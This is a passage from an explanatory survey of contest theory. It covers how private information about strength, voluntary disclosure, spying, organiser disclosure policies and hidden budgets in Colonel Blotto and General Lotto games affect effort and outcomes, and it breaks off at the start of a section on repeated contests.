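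Private information about strength has a different effect, because each player knows how much winning is worth to it. Suppose the same two players, with values of 1 or 4, compete in an all-pay contest. In equilibrium, a weak player picks an effort at random between 0 and 0.5 and a strong one between 0.5 and 2.5, so a strong player always beats a weak one.

| Match | Total effort, strengths known | Total effort, strengths private |
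|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 against 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 against 4 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.75 |

When strengths are private, weak players exert less effort and strong players exert more. A weak player's average effort falls from 0.31 to 0.25 and its chance of winning from 31% to 25%. A strong player's average effort rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and its chance of winning from 69% to 75%. Average gains stay at zero for weak players and 1.5 for strong ones. When strengths are known, the weak player wins one uneven match in eight, so the prize sometimes goes to the player who values it less. When strengths are private, the strong player always wins uneven matches, so the prize is worth more to its winner on average, and the extra effort uses up that increase.

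The pattern is the same if all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A player of strength v who makes the effort of a player of strength t wins with chance t. In equilibrium, t = v must be the best choice, which gives an effort of v²/2. Players with strengths below about 0.61 make less effort than they would on average if strengths were known, and stronger players make more. Wasser cites a proof by Morath and Münster that private information generally raises expected effort in all-pay contests, whereas in lottery contests it can raise or lower it.

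### When the number of rivals is unknown

Münster (2006) and Myerson and Wärneryd (2006) studied contests in which players do not know how many rivals they have. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* handles this by giving some types a budget of zero, since a rival who can spend nothing is equivalent to no rival.

In a lottery contest between equal players, each player's best effort is the average of what it would spend against each possible number of rivals, weighted by how likely it thinks each number is. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the contest is equally likely to have one player or three. A player in the contest should put the chance of having two rivals at three quarters, because the two sizes are equally likely and the larger contest includes three times as many players. It would spend 0.222 if it knew it had two rivals and practically nothing if it knew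 it was alone, so it spends 0.167.

Expected total effort is then 0.333, the same as if the players knew how many were competing. A contest that always had two players would have the same average number of players, but its total effort would be 0.5. When n equal players know their number, total effort is (n − 1)/n, which rises by less with each added player. Expected total effort is therefore always lower when the number of players is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average.

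A player can do worse when its rivals don't know whether it exists. Suppose two equally strong players know about each other, and there may be a third, just as strong, who knows about both. If the two know the third player exists, each of the three spends 0.222 and gains 0.111. If they think there is an even chance that it exists, they spend 0.238 each, because they may be competing only with each other. The third player, if it exists, then spends 0.214, wins 31% of the time and gains 0.096. If the two had never considered that it might exist, they would spend 0.25 each and it would gain 0.086. Secrecy hurts the third player here because its rivals do not reduce their effort as much as they would if they knew it existed.

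### Does uncertainty make players fight harder?

Uncertainty affects effort differently in lottery and all-pay contests. In the model of Sorokin and Matros, uncertainty lowers effort if a lead makes the trailing side try less (suppression) and raises effort if a lead makes the trailing side try harder (empowerment).

This follows from how a player's return on effort depends on its rival's effort. If a player makes effort x and its rival makes effort y, the return contains the term

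a·(2xy − y²),

where a is positive under suppression and negative under empowerment. When the rival's effort is uncertain, the average of y² is larger than the square of the average y, and the difference is the variance of y. A more variable rival therefore lowers the return on effort by a times this variance under suppression, and raises it under empowerment.

If a is zero and the other constants in their formula are 1, two players with a known cost of 0.5 per unit each make an effort of 0.25. Average effort stays at 0.25 if each player's cost is instead private and equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.85. The same uncertainty lowers average effort from 0.268 to 0.256 if a is 0.5, and raises it from 0.236 to 0.242 if a is −0.5. Sorokin and Matros prove that this pattern holds for any increase in the variance of costs that leaves the average cost the same, as long as every type still fights. Under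 strong suppression, players with high costs give up, so the result no longer applies.

Wasser's results show that uncertainty does not lower effort in all lottery contests, even though these contests have suppression built in. He compares private information with a contest in which no player knows anyone's cost, including their own. If average costs are the same for all players, total effort is lowest when no one knows any of the costs.

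The example with values of 1 and 4 shows why the two results differ. If both players knew only that the prize was worth 2.5 on average, total effort would be 1.25, and letting each player learn its own value would lower it to 1.025. If instead the prize is worth 1 to both players and effort costs either 1 or 0.25 per unit, the possible strengths are still 1 and 4, so total effort with private information is again 1.025. But if the players knew only that the average cost was 0.625, total effort would be 0.8, so in this case private information raises total effort.

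In a lottery contest between equals, effort is proportional to value and inversely proportional to cost, so a fall in cost raises effort by more than an equal rise lowers it. In Sorokin and Matros's model, without suppression or empowerment, effort falls linearly as cost rises, so spreading out costs does not by itself change average effort. In a lottery contest, spreading out costs can raise effort enough to outweigh suppression. Total spending in this example is nevertheless lower with private costs (0.41) than when the players know only the average cost (0.5), because the players who make the most effort are those with low costs.

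## When is a player better off showing its strength?

In a lottery contest in which only one side's strength is secret, the effect of showing it depends on how far that strength is from the opponent's. Before his case begins, the injured driver can send the insurer his full medical file or keep it to himself. If his injuries are severe, the insurer may conclude from the file that it will probably lose and should spend little on the case. But if the file shows that the two sides are evenly matched, the insurer will hire better lawyers.

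### The product rule

A player whose strength is hidden does better when its opponent exerts less effort. An opponent that cannot tell two types of player apart exerts an effort between the levels it would choose against each. Secrecy therefore helps the type that would have provoked more effort, while the other type is better off showing its strength.

The type closer in strength to its opponent provokes more effort, and the product of the two types' strength ratios, e_L·e_H, shows which type that is. Epstein and Mealem therefore need only this product to determine who gains from secrecy. If it is below 1, the strong type gains and the weak type loses. If it is above 1, the reverse is true. If it is exactly 1, secrecy makes no difference to either type.

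The table applies the rule to the quarter-or-equal and equal-or-nine examples, both with even odds.

| Hidden side's expected gain | Visible side knows the type | Visible side cannot tell | Visible side mistakes it for the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter as strong (could be equal) | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Equal (could be a quarter) | 0.25 | 0.327 | 0.36 |
| Equal (could be nine times) | 0.25 | 0.327 | 0.49 |
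| Nine times as strong (could be equal) | 0.81 | 0.735 | 0.694 |

A player nine times as strong as its opponent does better when its strength is known, because its lead discourages the opponent. An opponent that thinks it may be facing an equal spends about twice as much. The stronger player then spends 0.122 instead of 0.09, yet wins 85.7% of the time instead of 90%. A player that is only as strong as its opponent gains from the same uncertainty.

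The probability of each type affects how much secrecy helps or hurts a player, but not which type benefits. If the probability that the hidden side is nine times as strong is 90% instead of 50%, the visible side spends 0.111. The strong type's expected payoff is then 0.790, only 0.02 less than if it showed its strength, and the equal type's is 0.444.

With more than two types, Epstein and Mealem find that a type exactly as strong as the visible side always prefers secrecy, because a known opponent of equal strength provokes the most effort. The weakest type prefers to be known if the product of its strength and the strongest type's, each measured relative to the visible side, is below 1. The strongest prefers to be known if that product is above 1. If the hidden side is equally likely to be a quarter as strong as the visible side, equally strong or nine times as strong, the visible side spends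 0.169. Only the equal type gains from secrecy here, since the visible side would spend just 0.16 against the weakest type and 0.09 against the strongest if it knew which it faced.

### Choosing before the type is known

Before it starts its research, a firm may have to decide whether to publish the results. It does not yet know how strong it will be, so it has to weigh the gain from publishing if it turns out to be one type against the loss if it turns out to be the other.

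Epstein and Mealem prove that the player prefers secrecy if the product of the ratios is below 1, whatever the odds of each type. In the quarter-or-equal example, secrecy adds 0.077 to the equal type's gain and takes only 0.020 from the weak type's, which was already small. If the product is between 1 and 4, the player prefers openness, because the strong type's loss from secrecy outweighs the weak type's gain.

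When the product of the player's two possible relative strengths is above 4, either secrecy or openness can be better. Epstein and Mealem give an example in which the player is equally likely to be half as strong as its rival or 100 times as strong. Secrecy lowers the strong type's gain by 0.054 but raises the weak type's by 0.106, so the player prefers secrecy. If the types are instead a tenth as strong and 500 times as strong, the product is still 50, but the weak type is too weak to benefit much from secrecy. Its gain rises by only 0.016 while the strong type's falls by 0.020, so the player prefers openness. In the equal-or-nine example, the average gain is almost the same either way, at 0.531 under secrecy and 0.530 in the open. If the equal type has a probability of 80%, openness is very slightly better.

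### Why silence can give a player away

A player that knows its type may be unable to keep it secret. Suppose a claimant can prove how badly he is hurt with a certified medical file, and his case is either a quarter as strong as the insurer's or equal to it. A claimant with the weak case wants the insurer to know this, so he sends the file. The insurer can then infer that a claimant who sends nothing has the equal case. In the equal-or-nine example, the strong type sends the file, so the insurer can infer that a claimant who sends nothing is the equal type.

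Economists call this unravelling. With more types, it happens in steps. If the claimant's case could be a quarter as strong, equal or nine times as strong, the strongest type would provoke the least effort, so it has the most obvious reason to disclose. Once the insurer rules that type out, the weakest type also does better by disclosing, which leaves only the equal type.

Unravelling can leave both sides worse off, although each type that discloses acts in its own interest. In the quarter-or-equal example, the hidden side's average gain falls from 0.173 under secrecy to 0.145, and the visible side's falls from 0.459 to 0.445. Both would prefer a rule against disclosure, made before the hidden side learned its type. Ewerhart and Grünseis also find that unravelling can make players worse off, judged before they know their types.

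Unravelling depends on players being able to prove their strength. If the claimant can only describe his injuries, the equal type can claim to be the weak one. If the insurer believed him, it would spend 0.16 and he would gain 0.36, instead of the 0.25 he would gain if it knew his type. In the equal-or-nine example, the equal type has an even stronger reason to lie, since passing as nine times as strong would raise its gain from 0.25 to 0.49. Every type would make the same claim, so the insurer learns nothing from it. Epstein and Mealem prove that no equilibrium exists in which such claims reveal the player's type. Ewerhart and Lareida (2023) find that contestants always ignore unverifiable messages, even when a trustworthy third party passes them on.

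### When both sides have something to reveal

Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, extend the argument to contests in which both sides have private information that they can prove. Their main result is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome when a contest is "uniformly asymmetric", which means roughly that the same side is the favourite whatever the two sides' types. The weakest type of the underdog reveals itself so that the favourite will ease off, and the strongest type of the favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog. Once these types have revealed themselves, the next ones have the same reasons to do so. According to the University of Zurich's *Top Publication in Game Theory*, a summary of the paper, the same conclusion holds when only one side has private information.

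The 2023 version of the paper lists conditions under which disclosure breaks down. One is that the contestants are too similar in strength. The example from the previous section, in which each player values the prize at 1 or 4 with even odds, shows why. Suppose both players are expected to prove their values. A strong player then gains 1.78 on average and a weak one gains 0.145. If players take silence as a sign of weakness, a strong player does better by staying silent and gains 1.85, because a strong rival puts in less effort. If they take it as a sign of strength, a weak player does better by staying silent and gains 0.18, because a weak rival puts in less effort. If they hold any belief in between, both types are tempted to stay silent. But if everyone is silent, a strong player can raise its gain from 1.78 to 1.84 by proving its value, so complete secrecy does not last either.

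Disclosure also breaks down if players can commit to silence. In the quarter-or-equal example, a claimant would keep the average gain of 0.173 if, before his injuries were assessed, he signed away the right to release his file.

Serena's *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (2021) cites work by Kovenock, Morath and Münster showing that players have no incentive to reveal private information in all-pay contests, where the highest effort wins for certain. Ewerhart and Grünseis describe their own conclusion as the opposite of the one for these contests.

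### Costly displays

A player without proof can still demonstrate its strength through its actions. An army might hold large exercises near a border, for example. Such a display works only if copying it would take too many resources to be worthwhile for a weaker player.

In the equal-or-nine example, the equal type would gain 0.24 by passing as the strong type, while the strong type would gain only 0.116 by showing that it is not the equal type. If the display reduced both types' payoffs by the same amount, any reduction large enough to deter the equal type would also deter the strong type. The display works only if it reduces the strong type's payoff by much less. Suppose it takes 0.27 units of effective effort, which reduces the equal type's payoff by 0.27 and the strong type's by 0.03. The equal type does not make the display, because it would lose more than the 0.24 it could gain. The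 strong type's payoff is 0.78 after the display, compared with 0.735 if it had stayed hidden. The visible side also benefits when its rival is strong, because it stops wasting effort and gains 0.01 instead of losing 0.041 on average.

In *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022) study a newcomer, whose talent is known only to itself, who can display that talent before a contest with an incumbent whose talent everyone knows. They find that the newcomer puts resources into a display only when it is exceptionally talented, and that both sides then benefit, the incumbent because it exerts less effort. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that talented newcomers may want to look ordinary, or ordinary ones talented, depending on how the newcomer's likely talent compares with the incumbent's. The quarter-or-equal and equal-or-nine examples show the two cases.

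Many cultures discourage showing off. Denter and colleagues find that such norms raise total effort but make it less likely that the more talented contestant is selected. They conclude that the norms suit only settings where society cares mainly about effort.

### What spying is worth

If its rival will not reveal its strength, a player can try to find out. In the quarter-or-equal example, the visible side gains from spying only if it does so in secret. In the equal-or-nine example, it does slightly better if the rival knows about the spying. Its average gain is 0.102 if it does not know the rival's strength, 0.128 if it learns it secretly and 0.130 if it learns it openly. A strong rival that believes its strength is still hidden makes so much effort that the visible side does best to give up. If the strong rival knows it has been recognised, it makes less effort, and the visible side can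 compete with little effort for a one-in-ten chance of winning.

In practice, spies rarely learn everything, and their targets rarely know what the spies have learned. *Spying in Contests* (Chen, 2017) models this in an all-pay contest between two players who each place either a high or a low value on the prize. Before the contest, each player buys a private signal about the other's value and chooses how accurate it will be. Chen mentions that detectives working for Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, bribed cleaners at Microsoft's office to get at its rubbish.

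Chen finds that both players gain when the signals are informative but imperfect, even after paying for them. For example, if each player's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and each receives a free report on its rival that is right three times in five, a weak player gains 0.04 on average instead of nothing, and a strong player gains 1.64 instead of 1.5. Total effort falls from 1.75 to 1.57. A weak player who hears that its rival is strong tries less hard, and a strong player who hears that its rival is weak can win with less effort.

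Perfect signals would return the average gains to 0 and 1.5. If the signals are accurate enough, a weak player knows that its rival has probably recognised it, so it has to vary its effort to remain unpredictable. The strong player varies its effort over the same range, so knowing a rival's type is then little help in predicting its effort. With noisier signals, strong and weak players still behave very differently, so knowing the type is useful. The player being spied on also benefits, because it can guess what its rival has concluded and how the rival will act.

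These results suggest that the players could tell each other something about their strength instead of spying. In a second version of the model, each player chooses how accurate a signal to give its rival. Disclosure is free, and each player is bound by its choice but does not see the signal its rival receives. Some disclosure by both would raise both players' gains, but in every equilibrium at least one of them discloses nothing. A player can always do at least as well by making its own signal less informative, because an equally strong rival is then more likely to become discouraged.

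An agreement or a legal requirement could solve this problem. Chen shows that if both players had to disclose partial information, they would spend less in total than under complete secrecy. In a procurement contest, that would mean less money wasted on bids and bribes. The aircraft maker EADS, now Airbus, spent more than $200 million during a ten-year competition with Boeing to supply tanker aircraft to the US Air Force.

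### When an organiser would publish strengths

Sometimes the organiser of a contest knows the contestants' strengths and decides whether to reveal them. A company can tell candidates for a promotion who their rivals are, and a research funder can publish its shortlist. Most studies assume that the organiser wants to maximise total effort.

When only one contestant's strength is secret and that contestant has two possible types, the geometric-mean rule for total effort implies that the organiser should publish the strength if the visible contestant is stronger than that mean and conceal it if the visible contestant is weaker. *Information Disclosure in Contests* shows that the organiser cannot do better by releasing partial information, such as a test result that is sometimes wrong.

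For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 to the visible player and is equally likely to be worth a quarter or 1 to its rival, and effort costs both of them 1 per unit. Average total effort is 0.35 if the organiser publishes the rival's value and 0.321 if it keeps it secret. A report that is right three times in four produces 0.328, which is between the two. If the rival's value is instead equally likely to be 1 or 9, average total effort is 0.70 with publication and 0.857 with secrecy, because the visible player keeps fighting in the belief that its rival may be an equal.

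With three or more types, partial disclosure can be best. If the visible player is strong enough, the organiser should disclose every type. If it is somewhat weaker, the organiser should disclose every type except the top two, which it should leave indistinguishable from each other. These results assume that every type fights. *Partial information disclosure in a contest* finds that when some types give up, the results can apply more widely, but a different policy is sometimes best.

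An organiser may also be able to favour one contestant, for example by giving it extra training or easier duties. In *Competitive balance*, Clark and Kundu (2021) study an organiser that can scale a newcomer's effort up or down and release information about the newcomer's skill. If the newcomer is probably weak, the organiser should favour it and keep its skill secret. If the newcomer is probably strong, the organiser should handicap it and reveal its skill, so that the incumbent does not hold back out of uncertainty.

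Serena proves that the pattern in the earlier examples with values of 1 and 4 holds generally when each player is either strong or weak and only that player knows which. Publishing both types produces more effort than concealing them only if strong players are more common than weak ones. When strong players are common and types are concealed, a weak player usually meets a strong rival who expects a strong opponent and fights hard, so the weak player cuts its effort by more than it would if the rival knew it was weak. When strong players are rare and types are concealed, a strong player usually meets a weak rival who expects a weak opponent and so isn't discouraged. The strong player then has to try harder than it would if the rival knew it was strong.

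The organiser can do even better by publishing the players' types only when both are strong. Serena finds that this policy is best whatever the odds. The table shows total effort for players with values of 1 or 4 and even odds, a case in which always publishing and never publishing produce the same average.

| Organiser publishes | 4 against 4 | 1 against 1 | 1 against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
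| Always | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.025 |
| Never | 1.64 | 0.41 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| Only if both are strong | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 1.069 |
| Only if both are weak | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.925 |

Under the best policy, two strong players know that they are evenly matched and compete as hard as they can be made to. A strong player who is told nothing knows that its rival is weak. A weak player who is told nothing may still be facing an equal, so it tries harder than it would against a known strong rival, and the strong player has to respond.

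The organiser must be able to commit to this policy in advance. After seeing two weak players, it would be tempted to tell them so, because that would raise their total effort from 0.43 to 0.50. But players who were told nothing would then infer that their match was uneven, and the organiser would lose the benefit of concealing uneven matches. Serena finds that without commitment, the players make the same efforts as if the organiser always published their strengths.

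The advice also depends on the organiser's aim. If the organiser wants to maximise the strong player's chance of winning, or to keep total effort low, Serena's rule for choosing between always and never publishing reverses. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) study an all-pay contest where the hidden information is the value of the prize, not a player's strength. An organiser there that cares only about the winner's effort may do best to tell one player the value and bias the scoring in favour of the other.

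Whether strengths should be revealed also depends on the form of the contest. Private information generally raises effort in all-pay contests, so an organiser who wants more effort would keep strengths secret. Sorokin and Matros find that in their model the organiser should reveal nothing if a lead makes the trailing side's effort less effective, and everything if a lead makes it more effective. Serena's results show that this rule does not carry over to lottery contests, even though a lead also makes the trailing side's effort less effective there.

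## What does concealment gain when forces are spread over many fronts?

A general defending twenty towns can hide both the size of the army and the number of soldiers in each town. In the contests discussed so far, secrecy worked mainly by changing how much each side spent, because a side that expected a hopeless fight could save its money. Here the general has already paid for the soldiers and saves nothing by keeping them out of the battle, so secrecy can only change where the other side puts its forces.

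### The General Lotto game

The mathematician Émile Borel introduced the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two colonels simultaneously divide their forces among several fronts, and whoever sends more to a front takes it. Each colonel has to be unpredictable, because a rival who guessed the plan could send slightly more to most fronts and abandon the rest. This makes the game very hard to solve. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, credit an easier version to Hart, who relaxed the limit on forces in 2008. In this version, the General Lotto game, a side's forces have to match its budget only on average over its random choices, so it may send more than its budget on one occasion and less on another. With many similar fronts, highs on some largely offset lows on others.

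Suppose both sides know both budgets. In equilibrium, a side with budget A facing a side with budget B takes this share of the total value of the fronts:

A/(2B) if A is less than B,

1 − B/(2A) if A is at least B.

A side with half its rival's budget therefore takes 25%, one with an equal budget 50%, and one with twice the budget 75%.

The stronger side sends a random amount to each front, with every amount between zero and twice its average equally likely. The weaker side leaves some fronts empty and draws from the same range on the others. With half the stronger side's budget, it can do this on half the fronts, and it wins half of those on average. Moving its forces to other fronts would not help, because each extra unit on a front adds the same amount to its chance of taking that front until the win is certain. If some fronts are worth more, both sides scale their forces to the value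 of each front, and each side's average share of the total value stays the same.

Secrecy cannot leave both sides better off here, because their shares always add up to the whole and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the lottery contest with a rival that was either equally strong or a quarter as strong, secrecy did leave both sides better off on average, because they wasted less effort.

If the sides instead pay for each unit they send and have no budget limit, the game splits into a separate all-pay contest on each front. However, *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) reports a result by Roberson and Kvasov that, if the budgets are not too unequal, each solution of the Blotto game with fixed budgets matches a solution of a version in which forces also cost money.

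### One public budget and one secret budget

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, solve the game in which the visible side's budget is public and the hidden side's is either high or low. The visible side knows the two possible budgets and their odds but must use one plan for both cases, while the hidden side can use a different plan for each.

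A side that hides its budget does at least as well as it would if the budget were public, whether that budget is high or low. It can use the plan it would have used in the open, which guarantees it the same share whatever the visible side does. But on average it does no better than if it openly held its average budget, because a side with the average budget could copy its behaviour by choosing at random between the high-budget plan and the low-budget plan.

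The first of these limits removes the pressure to disclose that caused unravelling in lottery contests. In the General Lotto game, no type gains by proving its budget, whatever the visible side infers from its silence.

The table shows what the hidden side takes on average when the public budget is 1 and the high budget has a 25% chance.

| Hidden side's possible budgets | Budget revealed | Budget secret | Average budget held openly |
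|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 or 1 | 56.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 or 0.25 | 28.1% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 or 0.5 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 63.6% |
| 4 or 0 | 21.9% | 21.9% | 50.0% |

If the hidden side's budget is either 0.8 or 0.2, the visible side is stronger in both cases. Its best plan against any weaker rival is to draw the force for each front at random from between zero and twice its own average, so knowing the budget would not change what it does. The hidden side takes 40% of the fronts with the high budget and 10% with the low one, for an average of 17.5%. A side known to be weaker therefore gains nothing by hiding its exact budget.

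Secrecy starts to matter when the hidden side might be the stronger one, because the visible side's best plan then depends on its opponent's budget. If the visible side knew that budget was 2, it should abandon half the fronts and send up to 4 to each of the others, whereas if it knew the budget was 0.25, it should cover every front and send at most 2 to each.

If the hidden side's budget might be either 2 or 0.25, the visible side compromises by sending between 0 and 1.37 to a front about three quarters of the time and between 1.37 and 2.63 otherwise. A hidden side with the high budget sends between 1.37 and 2.63 to every front, so it beats all of the visible side's smaller forces. A hidden side with the low budget sends nothing to 64% of the fronts and between 0 and 1.37 to the rest.

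Secrecy raises the high-budget type's share from 75% to 88.1% and the low-budget type's from 12.5% to 13.9%. In a lottery contest with two types, by contrast, secrecy helps one type at the other's expense. Here the visible side cannot save its forces when it believes its opponent is probably strong, so the strong type loses nothing by hiding.

The theorem gives the average share directly. Write H and L for the high and low budgets, p for the chance of the high one and M for the average budget. With a public budget of 1, the share in this case is

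p + (1−p)·L/H + √(M·(1−p)·L)/H − (√((1−p)·L) + √M)²/(2H²).

For H = 2, L = 0.25 and p = 0.25, the average budget M is 0.6875, and the four terms add up to about 0.324 (0.250 + 0.094 + 0.180 − 0.199).

The theorem divides all possible pairs of budgets into five regions, which differ in how the visible side responds:

- In two of the regions, the high and low budgets are fairly close together, and the hidden side takes exactly what it would take if it openly held the average. One region covers averages below the public budget and the other covers averages above it. The pair 2 or 1 belongs here. If the high budget is no more than twice the low one, the pair always falls in one of these regions, whatever the odds.
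- In two others, the high budget is so large that the visible side plans only for the low one and concedes every front if the high one turns up. With a 25% chance of the high budget, this requires it to be at least 2⅓ times the public budget. The two regions differ in whether the low budget is above or below the public one. The pair 4 or 0.5 belongs here, and a hidden side with 4 takes everything instead of 87.5%.
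- The remaining region contains pairs that are far apart but do not justify giving up on the strong case, such as 2 or 0.25. The visible side has to compromise.

The last row of the table also falls in the compromise region, but the hidden side gains nothing from secrecy there. A hidden side with no forces loses every front whatever the visible side does, so the visible side can prepare for a budget of 4 at no risk. A bluff helps the hidden side only if its weak type can still win some fronts against an opponent preparing for the strong type.

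The last two columns of the table show that a side usually does better with a steady, known budget than with a hidden one that varies. A hidden side with a budget of 4 or 0.5 takes 43.8%, but it would take 63.6% if it openly held the average of 1.375 every time. A side that is already ahead gains less from an extra unit of force, so the high budgets do not make up for the low ones.

All these results depend on the visible side knowing the two possible budgets and their odds. Paarporn and colleagues leave games with more than two possible budgets to future work, because the equations may then have no unique solution.

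### Assigning forces at random

A side can also create uncertainty about its strength on purpose. Paarporn and colleagues study a commander with two subordinates, each of whom fights a separate opponent. The commander can announce how many troops each subordinate gets, or announce only the odds of each assignment and then choose one at random. The opponents see the announcement, choose how much force to bring, and fight a General Lotto game.

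If the commander and the opponents have fixed budgets and lose whatever they don't use, assigning troops at random gains the commander nothing. A subordinate with a random number of troops does no better on average than one who openly has the average number, and opponents have no reason to hold anything back. If forces cost money, the commander can gain up to four times as much from random assignment as from the best public assignment, because uncertain opponents may buy less.

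Suppose each opponent pays 1 per unit of force, the commander pays 2, and victory over each opponent is worth 1. The commander's best public assignment is to send 0.031 units to each subordinate. Each opponent then buys 0.125 units, and the commander takes 12.5% of the value on each front, a gain of 0.0625 after paying for its troops.

Now suppose the commander sends each subordinate 0.25 units with a 50% chance and nothing otherwise. An opponent who brings nothing still wins half the time. Each unit it buys, up to 0.25, would raise its expected share by exactly what the unit costs, and any further units would add less than they cost, so it has no reason to buy any. The commander therefore wins half the time at an average cost of 0.25. Its gain on each side is 0.25, four times as much as before.

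This example assumes that an opponent who is indifferent between several purchases chooses the smallest. This is harmless, since sending slightly more than 0.25 would make the opponent strictly prefer to buy nothing. The more important assumption is that the commander must stick to the announced odds. Once the opponents have bought nothing, the commander would do better to send a token force every time, and opponents who expected this would buy a token force of their own.

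The gain is exactly fourfold only if the commander's forces cost more than about 1.87 times as much per unit as those of the higher-cost opponent. Another condition involves the values at stake, but if both opponents have the same costs, it matters only when one fight is worth at least 13 times as much as the other.

If the commander's costs are lower than this, it can do well without secrecy. At a cost of 1.5 per unit, it can openly send 0.5 to each subordinate, which is enough to make the opponent give up. This gains it 0.25 on each front, compared with 0.33 under the best random assignment. Random assignment gains nothing if the commander's forces cost no more than its opponents'. It is therefore most useful to a side whose costs are too high to deter its opponents openly.

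### Knowing which front matters

A weaker side may be able to make up for its lack of forces with better information. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019), both sides know each other's budgets, but only the weaker side knows how much each front is worth.

Suppose there are two fronts, one worth 80% of the total value and the other 20%, and the stronger side thinks either is equally likely to be the valuable one. Budgets are exact, as in the Colonel Blotto game. If the weaker side has 60% of its rival's forces, knowing which front is valuable raises its average share from 25% to 40%. With two fronts, this knowledge helps the weaker side only if it has more than half its rival's forces, because a rival with more than twice as much can secure both fronts. Knowing which front is valuable never gives the weaker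 side more than half the total value.

With three fronts, a weaker side can take more than half of the total value if it alone knows which front matters most. Suppose the sides play a General Lotto game in which one front is worth ten times as much as each of the others and is equally likely to be any of the three. A side with half its rival's forces would take 25% if neither knew where the main front was. If it alone knows, it takes 56.3%, because it can concentrate on the main front while its rival has to guard all three. It could give up 60% of its forces in exchange for this knowledge and still take 25%.

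The advantage shrinks as the fronts become more alike. A side with half its rival's forces takes more than half the value only if each lesser front is worth less than about 18% of the main one. A side with a third of its rival's forces or fewer never takes more than half. The three-front results depend on a very regular pattern of values, with the main front equally likely to be in any position.

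### Scouts

Knowing where an opponent has sent its forces can also substitute for force. Brethouwer and colleagues study a game in which both sides know the budgets, but one has scouts. With some probability, the scouts report exactly how much the rival has sent to a front before their own side commits its forces there. After a report, that side sends either just enough to win or nothing. The problem came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, which was interested in drones that spot troops on the move.

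The table shows the share the scouting side takes on a single front, on average.

| Scouting side's budget relative to its rival's | No scouts | Scouts see 20% of deployments | Scouts see 50% | Scouts see 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 75.4% | 87.5% | 97.1% |

If the scouting side has fewer forces than its rival but enough to match every deployment its scouts see, seeing another 10% of the rival's deployments raises its share by five percentage points. Adding forces equal to 10% of the rival's produces the same gain. A side with half its rival's forces can therefore break even by seeing half of the rival's deployments.

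Beyond that point, more scouting is useless because the side doesn't have the forces to act on what it sees. The rival's best response is to send the same amount every time, so that a sighting reveals nothing new. Brethouwer and colleagues compare this to the war in Ukraine, where they argue that more intelligence from allies eventually stops helping if there are too few forces to use it. They do not test the model against data from the war.

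A side that is ahead gains more from information than from extra force. If it has 1.5 times its rival's forces and no scouts, seeing 20% of the rival's deployments raises its share by nearly nine percentage points, while adding forces equal to 20% of the rival's raises it by about four. The rival responds by taking more risks, leaving more fronts empty and sending larger forces to the others.

A side's best purchase therefore depends on the price of detection and its own budget. If full detection costs less than a force equal to its rival's, the side should buy both force and detection, even on a small budget. If full detection costs more, it should spend a small budget entirely on force. With a larger budget, it should also buy detection, and even give up some force to pay for it. This advice assumes that each extra bit of detection costs the same, though Brethouwer and colleagues acknowledge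 that the last details are usually the most expensive. The scouts in the model also never make mistakes or fall for decoys. For several fronts with different values and detection chances, the model generally gives only upper and lower limits on the share.

Scouting shows where a rival's forces are, while learning its budget shows how many it has. In the example with a hidden budget of 2 or 0.25, learning the budget would raise the visible side's share by 4.3 points, from 67.6% to 71.9%. It would gain about as much, 4.5 points, from seeing one in ten deployments of a rival that openly held the average budget. If the hidden budget were 0.8 or 0.2, learning it would not raise the visible side's share, but seeing some of the deployments still would.

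### Announcing where forces will go

Unpredictability is central to these games, but a side can sometimes gain by revealing where some of its forces will go. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021), one side can publicly and irrevocably place forces on some fronts. Its rival then either matches those forces or withdraws from those fronts, and the two sides compete for the other fronts with their remaining forces.

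If both sides value the fronts alike, openly committing forces to a front in advance can help the stronger side but never the weaker one. Suppose the stronger side has 1.5 units, its rival has 1, and there are two fronts worth 60% and 40% of the total. Without such a commitment, the stronger side would expect to take 66.7% of the total value. If it openly places just over 1 unit on the more valuable front, its rival cannot match it and has to withdraw from that front. The stronger side then has almost 0.5 units left against 1 on the other front, where it expects to take a quarter of the value, so its total share is about 70%.

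A weaker side can gain from publicly committing forces only if the two sides value the fronts differently. If it commits them to a front it values more than its rival does, the rival may withdraw. The commitment mostly protects it from ending up in a bad equilibrium, because this version of the game can have several, some much worse for the weaker side than others. A public commitment can improve on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but it usually beats the best by no more than about 1%.

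## When does it pay to look weak before the decisive round?

An engineering firm may compete with the same rival for a small contract this year and a much larger one next year. If it puts its best team on the small contract, the rival learns what the firm can do and prepares for the large one. When rivals meet more than once, early effort can unintentionally reveal strength.

Economists call the incentive to hold back early the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2008) describes it as a principal learning from an agent's early actions and later using that information against the agent. For example, a worker who shows how fast he can go may get a higher target next month. *Repeated contests with asymmetric information* (Münster, 2008) finds the same effect between rivals who can observe each other's effort. High-ability players sometimes make little effort in an early round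 to make their opponents think they have low ability.

### Sitting out the first round

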